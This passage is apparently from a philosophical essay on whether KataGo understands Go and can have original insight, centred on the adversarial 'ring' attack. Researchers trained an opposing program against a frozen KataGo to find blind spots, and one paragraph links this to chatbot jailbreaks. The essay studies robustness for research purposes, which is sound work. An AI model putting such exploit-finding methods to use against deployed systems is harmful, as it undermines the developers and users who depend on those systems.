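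Both of Marcus's points are correct, but they don't establish that KataGo lacks understanding. Nobody can be sure that a person will extend what they know to a new case either. KataGo also faces positions that nobody has played before in almost every game, and it judges most of them better than any professional. The exploit shows that its knowledge fails to extend to one kind of position, which is a smaller and more interesting finding. Marcus also groups the result with the errors of chatbots and the troubles of driverless cars. These may have a common cause, but a Go match cannot establish one.

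Wang, Gleave and their colleagues were more cautious. They write about "blind spots" and vulnerabilities, and conclude that a more capable system is not always more robust, where robust means performing acceptably even in the worst case. They looked for such weaknesses from the start. Gleave told Marcus that the team first constructed a position by hand that KataGo totally misjudged, and that finding an attack was not very hard after that. Their paper mentions KataGo's understanding only in passing, when explaining that the later training on rings was meant to improve the program's "understanding of cyclic positions". The phrase implies that a program can understand some positions better than others.

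In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (July 2024), Gleave said his team had started calling Go programs "typically superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's author, preferred "superhuman on average" and agreed that they are not superhuman in the worst cases. Both terms describe how well the programs play, not whether they understand Go. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, warned in the same article that the results only superficially suggest that people will keep important cognitive advantages over AI. He thought the main lesson was that people do not fully understand the systems they build.

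*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* comes closest to the narrow conclusion. Its author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors would learn robust concepts of liberties and of living and dead groups, because Go has few concepts and these are fundamental. Instead, KataGo had learned similar concepts that worked well enough in training but failed under attack. The author took this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts fit the structure of the subject. One commenter agreed, and described KataGo's concept as almost identical to the real concept of liberties but distinct from it. Another thought it fairer to say that KataGo had almost learned the real concept.

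The two commenters were describing the same behaviour. If the program's way of counting agrees with the rules in more than 99.9 per cent of games, it is misleading to say without qualification that the program has no concept of liberties. It fails to distinguish the ring it can leave alone from the ring it must save.

### What understanding requires

Whether this failure is evidence about KataGo's grasp of Go as a whole depends partly on what understanding is. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a demanding answer in *Understanding Why* (2016). To understand why something is so, a person must be able to follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and must be able to do the same in similar cases. If a professional tells a spectator that a group is lost because it has three liberties and the opposing group has five, the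 spectator knows why the group is lost. On Hills's view, they understand why only if they could also work out what would happen if the group had six liberties.

KataGo cannot explain anything in words, so it fails part of Hills's test in every position. That failure is unrelated to the exploits, and perhaps a player who never speaks should not fail for that reason alone. Play can test whether KataGo draws the right conclusion from the reasons and adjusts it when the reasons change. It does this very well for ordinary groups, but for large rings its conclusion changes with something that is not a reason. Hills's account concerns particular facts, so KataGo can have some of what it takes to understand why one group is dead and lack it for another. The account does not directly settle whether the program understands Go.

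*Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) gives an account that suits KataGo better. On this view, understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways, and the practical effects determine which representations count. Trying out moves on a simulated board looks like this kind of manipulation, and it is clearly useful. When stones form a ring, the representation misleads the program, and manipulating it helps too slowly. Wilkenfeld requires the representation to be mental, and one may deny that a program has a mind, but losing a ring of stones isn't evidence either way.

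Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding has to be accurate. Andreas Søndergaard describes the main division as between factivists, who say it does, and manipulationists, who say understanding is an ability to manipulate representations. The difference affects how to judge KataGo's ordinary games. Suppose Wu is right that the network counts liberties by a rule that works for every shape except a loop. A factivist could object to the false rule even where it gives the right number, whereas a manipulationist would object mainly where it leads to bad moves. Wilkenfeld's *Muddy understanding* (2017) accommodates both concerns by treating accuracy and ability as separate standards for assessing an understanding. By these standards, KataGo has enormous ability at Go but represents at least one part of the game inaccurately.

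The philosopher Catherine Elgin treats understanding as a matter of degree. In *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), she describes a child who thinks that humans descended from apes. A biologist would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. The child's belief is false, but the child has some grasp of evolution and is better placed to learn more about it than a child who thinks that humans descended from butterflies. By this standard, a false rule for counting liberties can be part of a real but imperfect understanding of capture.

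Even if understanding comes in degrees, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) point out in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that there may be a minimum someone has to reach before it is true to say that they understand. The broad conclusion that KataGo does not understand Go would then be correct if KataGo fell below the minimum for Go. If the minimum is to get every elementary case right, KataGo falls short, but so do many people who play well. If it is to judge soundly across nearly all the positions that arise in the game, KataGo is far above it.

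A defender of the broad conclusion could reply that KataGo's failure with rings is evidence about how it judges other positions. A pupil who multiplies correctly up to twelve times twelve and then answers at random has probably memorised a table, and the wrong answers change what we think of the right ones. Perhaps the rings show that KataGo's good judgements also come from something other than understanding.

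This is a better argument than pointing to the size of the blunder, but the details of the failure don't support it. KataGo's mistakes about rings are systematic, and it cannot have memorised its good judgements, since most of the positions are new to it. If Wu is right that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, it is like a pupil who adds the same column twice. The pupil's method is faulty, but the error doesn't show that they don't know what adding is for. However, Wu's explanation is unconfirmed. If the network judges ordinary groups by superficial resemblance as well, the broad conclusion would be much more plausible.

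### The objection that rings are rare

Understanding should carry over to unfamiliar cases, so misjudging large rings may count against KataGo even though it hardly ever saw them in training. People's understanding of capture does seem to carry over to rings. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes Pelrine's remark that the danger would be "quite easy to spot" for a human. Tseng and colleagues add that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack.

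People start with an advantage, because a teacher gives them a definition of liberties that covers rings without mentioning them, while KataGo has to learn to count liberties from the results of games. This may explain why people can judge a ring the first time they see one and KataGo cannot. But the gap remains whatever its cause, just as a pupil whose school never taught fractions still does not understand them.

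The claim about people rests mostly on the experience of Go players. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which beginners judged ring positions for the first time. The ring adversary's low rank on a public server is only indirect evidence, because it played as if its human opponents were KataGo, so they may never have faced the trap in its strongest form.

Loops can mislead people as well. Players who see a two-headed dragon for the first time apply a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups but fails for this one, much as KataGo seems to do when counting liberties. They usually stop making the mistake once someone explains it. The rarity of these shapes therefore explains the first mistake in both cases, but KataGo still misjudged some rings after training on others for more than a year.

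### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is how well they use it on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a very long sentence has run out of memory but still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine may have the capacity a test is meant to measure but fail the test because of a limit on how it takes in or reports information. He recommended giving people and machines similar limits before comparing them.

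KataGo's most obvious limit is how much it can search in the time available. Some of its ring mistakes look like failures of performance, because deeper search corrects them, but in some harder positions even a billion visits did not help.

The billion visits alone do not settle the question, because a Monte Carlo tree search with unlimited time would eventually find the best move in any position, even if its network had learned nothing. If every mistake that unlimited search could correct counted as a failure of performance, no program of this type could lack a concept, and the distinction would be useless.

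Longer calculation does not explain KataGo's errors in the minimal pairs, as it might explain a tired player's, because closing the ring adds no liberties to count and no moves to read. A closed ring might still be harder to process if keeping track of the stones already counted takes more layers than a convolutional network has available. The failure would then be partly due to limited capacity, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost ring-shaped groups.

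The programmer Bram Cohen, in *The weakness of AI Go programs*, suggests something closer to hidden competence. He separates tactics, which a player works out by looking ahead, from position, which covers all other signs of who is better off. In a game where a black group and the white group inside it each had only one eye, he thinks the program may have registered this but kept playing elsewhere because the position looked good overall. If he is right, the network contained the relevant knowledge but gave it too little weight in the final judgement. This is possible, but nobody has yet found a correct count of a ring's liberties inside the network. Finding one would be strong evidence that the fault lies in performance rather than competence.

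Tseng and colleagues offer a more practical measure, inference-compute robustness, which is the extent to which a program can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by computing more during the game. KataGo does well by this measure on ordinary large groups that are short of liberties, because a short search corrects its mistakes about them, but it does badly on the longest ring traps. So some of KataGo's losses to the ring attack are failures of performance, while its first judgement of a closed ring is a failure of competence.

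### Errors that follow real patterns

Another defence of the program comes from research on image recognition. Adding faint noise to a photograph of a dog can make an image classifier label it a cat, while people see no difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered many pictures in this way, gave each one the wrong label that the noise had produced, and trained a new network on them. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The noise must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although people don't use them.

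In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that if networks detect useful patterns that people miss, it is hasty to treat every error on an adversarial example as proof that the machine understands nothing. Some of these patterns may be worth studying scientifically, while others may be by-products of how the networks process data.

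KataGo's error may have started with a real pattern too. Wu's estimate of one game in a thousand covers only large rings that are not already strong or alive for some other reason. If most large rings in self-play were safe for such reasons, a closed ring would have been a good sign of safety in those games, and training would have rewarded the network for relying on it.

This would explain the mistake, but it would still be a mistake under the rules of Go. The ring comes off the board once the opponent fills its last liberty, and KataGo's own search finds the same result if it gets as far as the capture. Classifying photographs is different because people decide what counts as a cat, so one could argue that a network which sorts them differently is using another standard.

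A sign of safety is also different from a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a reading of Aristotle on which the highest kind of knowledge requires grasping a thing's cause as well as the thing itself, and notes that this often does not match present-day ideas of understanding. Not all modern accounts require this much, but most would distinguish a player who relies on a sign from one who sees what makes a group safe. A group is safe because it has two eyes or enough liberties, or because the opponent cannot surround it. A ring shape is at most a sign of safety. If KataGo learned to rely on that sign, it learned a pattern that held in its training games but missed part of what makes a group safe.

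### Whether a person would survive the same attack

This comparison strongly favored people because nobody attacked them in the same way. The ring adversary played about a million training games against versions of KataGo that never learned from losing. No one could do that to a person, who would remember the earlier games and eventually refuse to play. Professionals may therefore have equally absurd weaknesses that nobody has had the means to find.

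Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* discussed this possibility using chess. One imagined a simulator of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, that an attacker could consult millions of times while training a program to beat him. The explainer's author expected such a program to find flaws in Carlsen's play, but not ones that a generally weak player could exploit. Only a top grandmaster could use them, if they were comprehensible at all. The one exception the author allowed was if two silly opening moves gave Carlsen a stroke and he started to play at random, which would not really count as beating him.

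The author's expectation is reasonable, but it is a guess. Before 2022, many people would have guessed the same about KataGo.

Experiments on vision provide a little evidence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to mislead a set of image classifiers, then showed the photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong category. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance would predict, although the changes were very faint.

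These effects are much weaker than that of the ring attack, which beat KataGo in more than 90 per cent of games at superhuman settings. But the researchers designed the alterations to fool networks and then tried them on people. An attack optimised against a particular person's brain might have a much stronger effect.

Ordinary visual illusions are a closer parallel. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. They still look unequal after the viewer measures them. People don't conclude that the viewer lacks the concept of length, because the viewer can measure the lines and accept the result. Wu made a similar comparison, in which KataGo's first guess corresponds to the viewer's first impression and its search corresponds to measuring the lines.

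The comparison with visual illusions works well for the passing exploit, which a small amount of search defeats, but less well for rings of stones. A ruler gives the same reading however the lines look, but KataGo's search depends on the same network that misjudges the rings. KataGo has no other method to use, whereas a person who doubts a first impression can count the liberties one by one.

People can also learn from a loss, as Pelrine did when he adapted an attack that had repeatedly failed against a retrained KataGo. A player who has lost a ring, or has heard what went wrong, can watch for rings from the next game on. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so even if its search discovers at the last moment that a ring is dead, that discovery is lost when the game ends, and the same trick works again.

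This difference is real, but it comes partly from how the test was set up. The researchers deliberately kept the network fixed because people usually use trained networks that way. KataGo's developers keep training new versions, so a fairer counterpart to a person who learns would be the whole project, including its training. After the project responded to the exploit, its networks were beating the original ring adversary within months. However, they learned less from many thousands of games than a person learns from a sentence, and new ring attacks kept beating them.

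A player can also understand the game without being able to learn. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form new memories, yet they can still follow an argument while it lasts. Understanding should be judged by what a player can do with the knowledge they already have. A Go player who lost the ability to form new memories today could still count the liberties of a ring of stones tomorrow, even if they had never seen one before. KataGo's fixed network often cannot, which supports the narrow conclusion even after allowing for the unequal test.

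### How far the result reaches

The evidence comes almost entirely from networks trained to play Go, most of them by self-play. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest many other systems were vulnerable too. They accept that Go programs may instead be unusually vulnerable. Both are possible, since strength in ordinary games turned out to be a poor guide to how easily a program can be exploited. Chess programs misjudge fortress positions, which suggests that similar gaps exist in at least one other game, but nobody has found a chess exploit that beats the best programs as reliably as the ring exploit beats KataGo.

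Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers cannot solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little prospect in the near term of fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to give out information its developers trained it to withhold. The repeated failure to repair KataGo gives his inference some support, but the inference is about how hard it is to remove weaknesses from a trained network, not about what language models understand.

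In his testimony, Russell suggested that ChatGPT might not be consulting any coherent internal model of the world when it answered, partly because it had contradicted itself about whether an elephant is bigger than a cat. Like the argument from rings, this infers a missing concept from an elementary mistake. Russell called the evidence anecdotal, and it is weaker than the evidence about KataGo, which comes from many hundreds of games and from positions that differ by a stone or two. The example also dates from December 2022, and language models have changed greatly since then.

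By 2026 language models were solving open problems in mathematics, and KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups of stones provides almost no evidence about systems like that. KataGo's network learned only from positions and results, and nobody can explain to it what a liberty is. A language model learns from text that includes definitions, explanations and corrections, and a user can explain a mistake to it in the middle of a task.

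A model that produces a correct proof may still fail to recognise the same idea in an unfamiliar setting. Finding out would require testing the model directly, for instance with pairs of problems that differ only in one condition that determines the answer.

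## Can a program with such gaps have original insight?

A program that misjudges rings may still have good ideas about the rest of the game. Professionals now base much of their opening play on moves that programs found first, above all the early invasion at the 3-3 point. David Silver, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, calls AlphaGo's move 37 a clear case of a computer being creative. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down. Go players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake.

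Praise like Silver's can mean that the move was new and good, that the process behind it grasped why it was good, or that the program deserves the credit. The first can be true even if nothing that produced the move grasped why it was good, or if somebody else deserves the credit.

### New ideas, accidents and authors

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to have ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new in history or new only to the person or program that has it. A girl who had never read *Macbeth* but compared sleep to someone mending a sleeve would be no less creative because Shakespeare made the comparison first. When AlphaGo began invading early, the idea was close to new in history. KataGo found the move later by learning from its own games, so it was new only to KataGo. The distinction matters because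 AlphaGo made the invasion famous, but KataGo's losses of ring-shaped groups are the best documented.

Boden considers the deepest creativity to be the kind that transforms a whole style of thinking. Her example in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) is the chemist August Kekulé, who had to give up the assumption that carbon atoms form open strings before he could propose that benzene is a ring. In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), Marta Halina argues that AlphaGo did something similar for Go. But Kekulé changed his own assumptions, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play and had never learned that an early invasion was bad, so it had no such assumption to give up. It explored the legal moves, and the transformation occurred in the thinking of the players who studied its games.

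Novelty and value are not enough for insight, because both can come about by accident. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) discusses a case from the philosopher Berys Gaut, in which someone knocks over a set of paints and the spill makes a beautiful picture. Similarly, the program that played at random near the edge of the board sometimes beat KataGo when KataGo did not search, but nobody credits that program with an idea.

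Many philosophers also think creativity requires an agent, someone who acts intentionally. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, hold that real creativity expresses agency, so a good result is not enough. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that following rules can be creative but argues that the rules of generative AI only model some functions of agency and do not amount to it.

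Lindsay Brainard argues in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* that creativity also requires curiosity. She compares a carpenter who builds a dollhouse from a plan with one who starts from a vague idea and wants to see what she can make. Both dollhouses may be beautiful, but only the second carpenter was creative. Brainard thought the language models of 2023 could create without being creative, because it did not matter to them whether they learned anything. The same presumably applies to KataGo. Its search formula favours moves it has seldom tried, which is a kind of exploration, but it does not matter to KataGo what it finds.

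If creativity requires agency or curiosity, the exploits don't affect whether KataGo is creative, because it would lack both even if it had never misjudged a ring. The exploits matter only to people willing to consider that a program could be creative.

Pearson's group would drop the demand for conscious intention and define creativity as the ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. An artist's stated intention is then one sign of that ability, along with repeated success and adapting to obstacles. Part of their case is that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news. This is weak evidence, as they partly admit, because people also use the phrase when they deny that AI is creative. Their definition is more persuasive. It explains why spilling paint by accident isn't creative, and it allows that a program could be creative if it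 keeps finding good moves in positions nobody has seen before.

### How psychologists test animals for insight

Psychologists who study animals have long had to judge insight without asking for an explanation. In one test, food hangs from a perch on a string too long to pull up in one go. Halina describes a raven that pecked at the string a few times, then pulled up a length, stood on it, and pulled again, continuing for thirty steps without a mistake. Researchers who credit such birds with insight usually mean that the bird can try out the solution in its head and draw on knowledge of how things behave in general, not just in one familiar task.

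Halina thinks AlphaGo has something like the first capacity. Its tree search tries out moves without playing them, including moves its training did not recommend. But AlphaGo lacks general knowledge, because it learned only about a 19×19 board under one set of rules. In Tibetan Go a player earns extra points for holding all four corners, and in the Korean variant bangneki the loser pays a fixed stake for every ten points of margin. AlphaGo could not play either game, though people adapt to such changes easily. KataGo can handle several rule sets and board sizes, but it trained on them, so this does not show that it can adapt to new ones.

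Animal researchers also require that the problem be new to the animal. By that standard the 3-3 invasion is a poor candidate for insight, because AlphaGo Zero could try it throughout self-play and learn from the results. Move 37 is a better candidate, because the position had almost certainly never come up in training and the program examined the move in simulation before playing it.

Even clever behaviour in a new situation can be misleading evidence of insight. In 2002, after another crow stole her hooked wire, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift out a small bucket of food. This looked like a textbook case of insight, but Betty sometimes modified one end of a tool and then tried to use the other, and biologists later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools anyway. Her mistake counted against her because it concerned hooks. Researchers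 would have learned nothing about whether she knew what a hook was for if she had been hopeless at opening jars.

### Whether one gap cancels the credit

On the strictest view, a program this brittle deserves no credit for insight, because insight requires a concept that holds across cases. A program whose idea of a safe group fails on rings has no sound idea of safety to apply anywhere. This view is right about the lost ring, where KataGo showed no insight. But it also implies that there was no insight behind the early invasion, which is much harder to accept. Professionals have kept playing the move for years against opponents with every reason to refute it, and it works for players who can count a ring's liberties correctly.

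The strict view would also disqualify many people who are credited with original insight. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who largely taught himself mathematics, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913 with pages of new theorems. He also claimed to have a formula for the number of primes below any given number, with an error that would stay small however large the number. The claim was false, and Hardy blamed Ramanujan's ignorance of the theory of functions of a complex variable, by then a standard part of the subject. The formula was accurate over the range that anyone could check but went wrong beyond it, somewhat as a rule for counting liberties might work on every group except a ring. Ramanujan's correct theorems are still considered insights.

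Michael Faraday had a more elementary gap: he knew hardly any mathematics and couldn't read equations that plenty of students could have worked through. Yet he discovered electromagnetic induction and introduced the lines of force from which field theory grew. In 1857 he asked James Clerk Maxwell whether mathematicians could put their results into ordinary language so that experimenters like him could use them.

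The comparison is too generous to KataGo in one respect, because Faraday knew what he lacked and asked for help, whereas KataGo still gives itself a high chance of winning while its ring is dying. Anyone who relies on the program therefore cannot tell from its confidence which of its judgements to doubt. The strict view is sensible advice about trust, since there is good reason to check the program's next idea, just as Hardy had good reason to want a proof of Ramanujan's next formula. But it is a poor rule for assigning credit, because misplaced confidence is no reason to withdraw credit for an idea that has already survived checking.

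### Credit for one idea at a time

Betty's case suggests a more forgiving rule, under which a gap counts against an idea only if both rest on the same faulty judgement. The program's ignorance of rings would then count against the invasion only if the same faulty judgement made it favour the invasion.

That is unlikely because neither White's corner group nor Black's wall usually forms a large ring. If David Wu is right that the network miscounts liberties only on loops, the flaw would hardly affect its evaluation of these shapes. The wall's value depends on later fights, one of which could produce a ring, but endangered rings are far too rare to change the value of an opening.

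But Wu may be wrong. If the network evaluates every group by its resemblance to groups that survived in training, then it evaluates rings and walls in the same way, and the invasion would be a good move chosen for a bad reason. A rough check would be to compare how networks evaluate the invasion before and after training on rings. That training changed how they evaluate most rings, and if the two kinds of evaluation were closely connected, it might also have changed their evaluation of the invasion. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

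A critic could also object that the local rule is too lenient, because one can always draw an idea's boundaries to include the program's successes and exclude its failures. "Insight" would then mean no more than success. To avoid this, one has to fix the range of an idea before looking at the results. For the invasion, the range should at least include corners where a nearby stone makes the wall stronger or weaker, since players think the move depends on the wall's strength. A program that invaded regardless of the wall's strength would lack insight, even if invading were a good habit.

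This view is the most defensible of the three when the range is fixed in advance. Someone who holds it treats KataGo as people treat Ramanujan, and can still count a gap against an idea, as researchers did with Betty.

### Credit for the result, or for everyone involved

One could also judge only the result, regardless of what the program understands. Teresa Amabile, a psychologist whose view Pearson and colleagues discuss, says that judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from. By this standard the invasion is creative, the lost ring is just a bad result, and neither judgment affects the other. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, call this approach functionalist and distinguish it from an ontological one. They warn that verdicts depend heavily on the definition. This applies to Go too, because a judge who sees only results has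 to count the edge-playing program as creative along with AlphaGo.

*Creativity and AI*, a reply to Boden, argues that she applies a double standard. She counts a surprising combination or exploration as a creative product, but for "real" creativity she also requires autonomy, intention, emotion and consciousness, which the reply considers a standard modelled on people. The charge has some force. But one can reject these extra requirements and still ask whether a process was better than an accident, since that question does not require emotion or consciousness.

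A more interesting version credits the whole process, including training, search and the people who made sense of the result. For the invasion, DeepMind's engineers built the training, self-play produced the move, and professionals worked out which continuations to keep and why the wall was worth less than their teachers had said. Responsibility for the lost ring is shared too. Wu chose the design and the training method, self-play produced hardly any endangered rings, and the network learned a judgement that nobody had intended.

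Programmers can share the credit without deserving all of it. Pearson's group points out that people who build generative systems often cannot foresee what those systems will produce, and DeepMind could not foresee the 3-3 invasion. Kieval, in *Artificial achievements*, argues that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was an achievement of the system itself. Duede (2026), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, distinguishes creative products from creative approaches, and worries that some uses of AI in mathematics displace the creative use of a field's own expertise. By that distinction, a Go player who memorises the invasion from a screen acquires a creative product but does not use a creative approach.

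The view of the whole process seems right as history. It is less useful for deciding whether the program had an insight, because a process that includes professional Go players will contain some understanding regardless of what the program contributed.

### The adversary as a discoverer

The program that beat KataGo is a harder case than KataGo. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had come up with its plan before. The plan surprised nearly everybody, and it was valuable to a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. If newness, surprise and value are enough for an original insight, the program had one about Go, even though it loses to novices.

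Most people will feel that the adversary didn't understand KataGo's weakness, and some evidence supports them. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict replies and rarely beat other programs, whereas Kellin Pelrine, a human player, beat Leela Zero without such help. Wang's team also raises the possibility that the adversary misjudges rings itself, since it sometimes failed to capture one when it could have. If it overrates rings too, it can hardly have understood that KataGo does.

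These complaints must be applied equally to both programs, though. The adversary stumbled on its plan over a million training games, but KataGo learned its openings in much the same way. Dharna and colleagues stress that the same kind of optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits. The adversary's low rank doesn't settle the question either. If KataGo's openings can count as insight despite its ignorance of rings, so can the adversary's ring attack, despite its ignorance of nearly everything else.

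The two programs do differ in how widely their ideas apply. The early invasion works against every kind of opponent in many different games, and several programs discovered it independently. The adversary's plan works only against players who misjudge rings, and it worked best against the program it had trained on. KataGo does better on this test, but the difference is one of degree. The adversary's success was also more than an accident. Its estimates of who was winning were steadier than KataGo's during the fights over rings, and it carried out its plan in games that differed from one another.

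The ability account helps distinguish a trained adversary from the method used to train it. A trained adversary repeats one exploit, while the method has produced the passing trick, the ring, the gift of two stones and several new kinds of ring. It needed the researchers' help, since the ring appeared only after they had blocked the passing trick. If anything here has a repeatable ability to discover weaknesses, it is the method together with the people who use it. Wang and colleagues seem to share this view, since they recommend such attacks as a tool for finding hidden flaws.

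People have a better claim than the adversary to the idea that Go programs misjudge large rings. Pelrine used the game records to work out a plan he could use against other programs, and Wu proposed a reason why it works. The adversary found the winning play, but nothing in its record shows that it had the general idea.

### Telling insight from well-aimed search

A stricter test of KataGo needs evidence about its judgement that results alone cannot give, and altered rules are one source. Suppose a variant awarded a large bonus for corner points, or joined the left and right edges of the board so that a plain row of stones could form a ring. A person who knows why the invasion works, or what a liberty is, could adjust after a sentence of explanation. KataGo cannot use that explanation, so a fair test would compare the number of games it needs to adapt with the number a new network needs to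 learn the variant from scratch. If the trained network needed nearly as many, little of what it knew would have carried over.

Minimal pairs take less work, and researchers have so far used them more on the program's failures than on its good ideas. For the invasion, one could add a stone that repairs a weak point in Black's wall and see whether the program becomes less likely to invade. A second pair would differ only by an irrelevant change in a distant corner, which should not affect the program's response. KataGo fails this kind of test on rings. It might well pass on openings, and a pass without search would be especially informative because the judgement would have to come from the network rather than from reading ahead.

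We can test an explanation of a program's play by its predictions. Wu's account of the ring error implies that the misjudgement should disappear once a cross-cut breaks the loop, and it does. Similarly, if the program invades because the wall still has weak points, that explanation should predict whether it will invade in new positions better than the simple assumption that it tends to play in corners.

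Even if the predictions are accurate, KataGo might be following a habit that merely coincides with the reason. To rule that out, researchers would have to find where the network represents the wall's weak points, alter that signal and see whether the preference for the invasion changes too. Brainard borrows an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thinks we should judge El Greco differently if an astigmatism kept him from seeing how elongated his figures were, because he would never have seen what we admire in the paintings. Similarly, if KataGo invaded just as readily after every weak point in the wall was gone, players would be admiring a reason that had played no part in the move.
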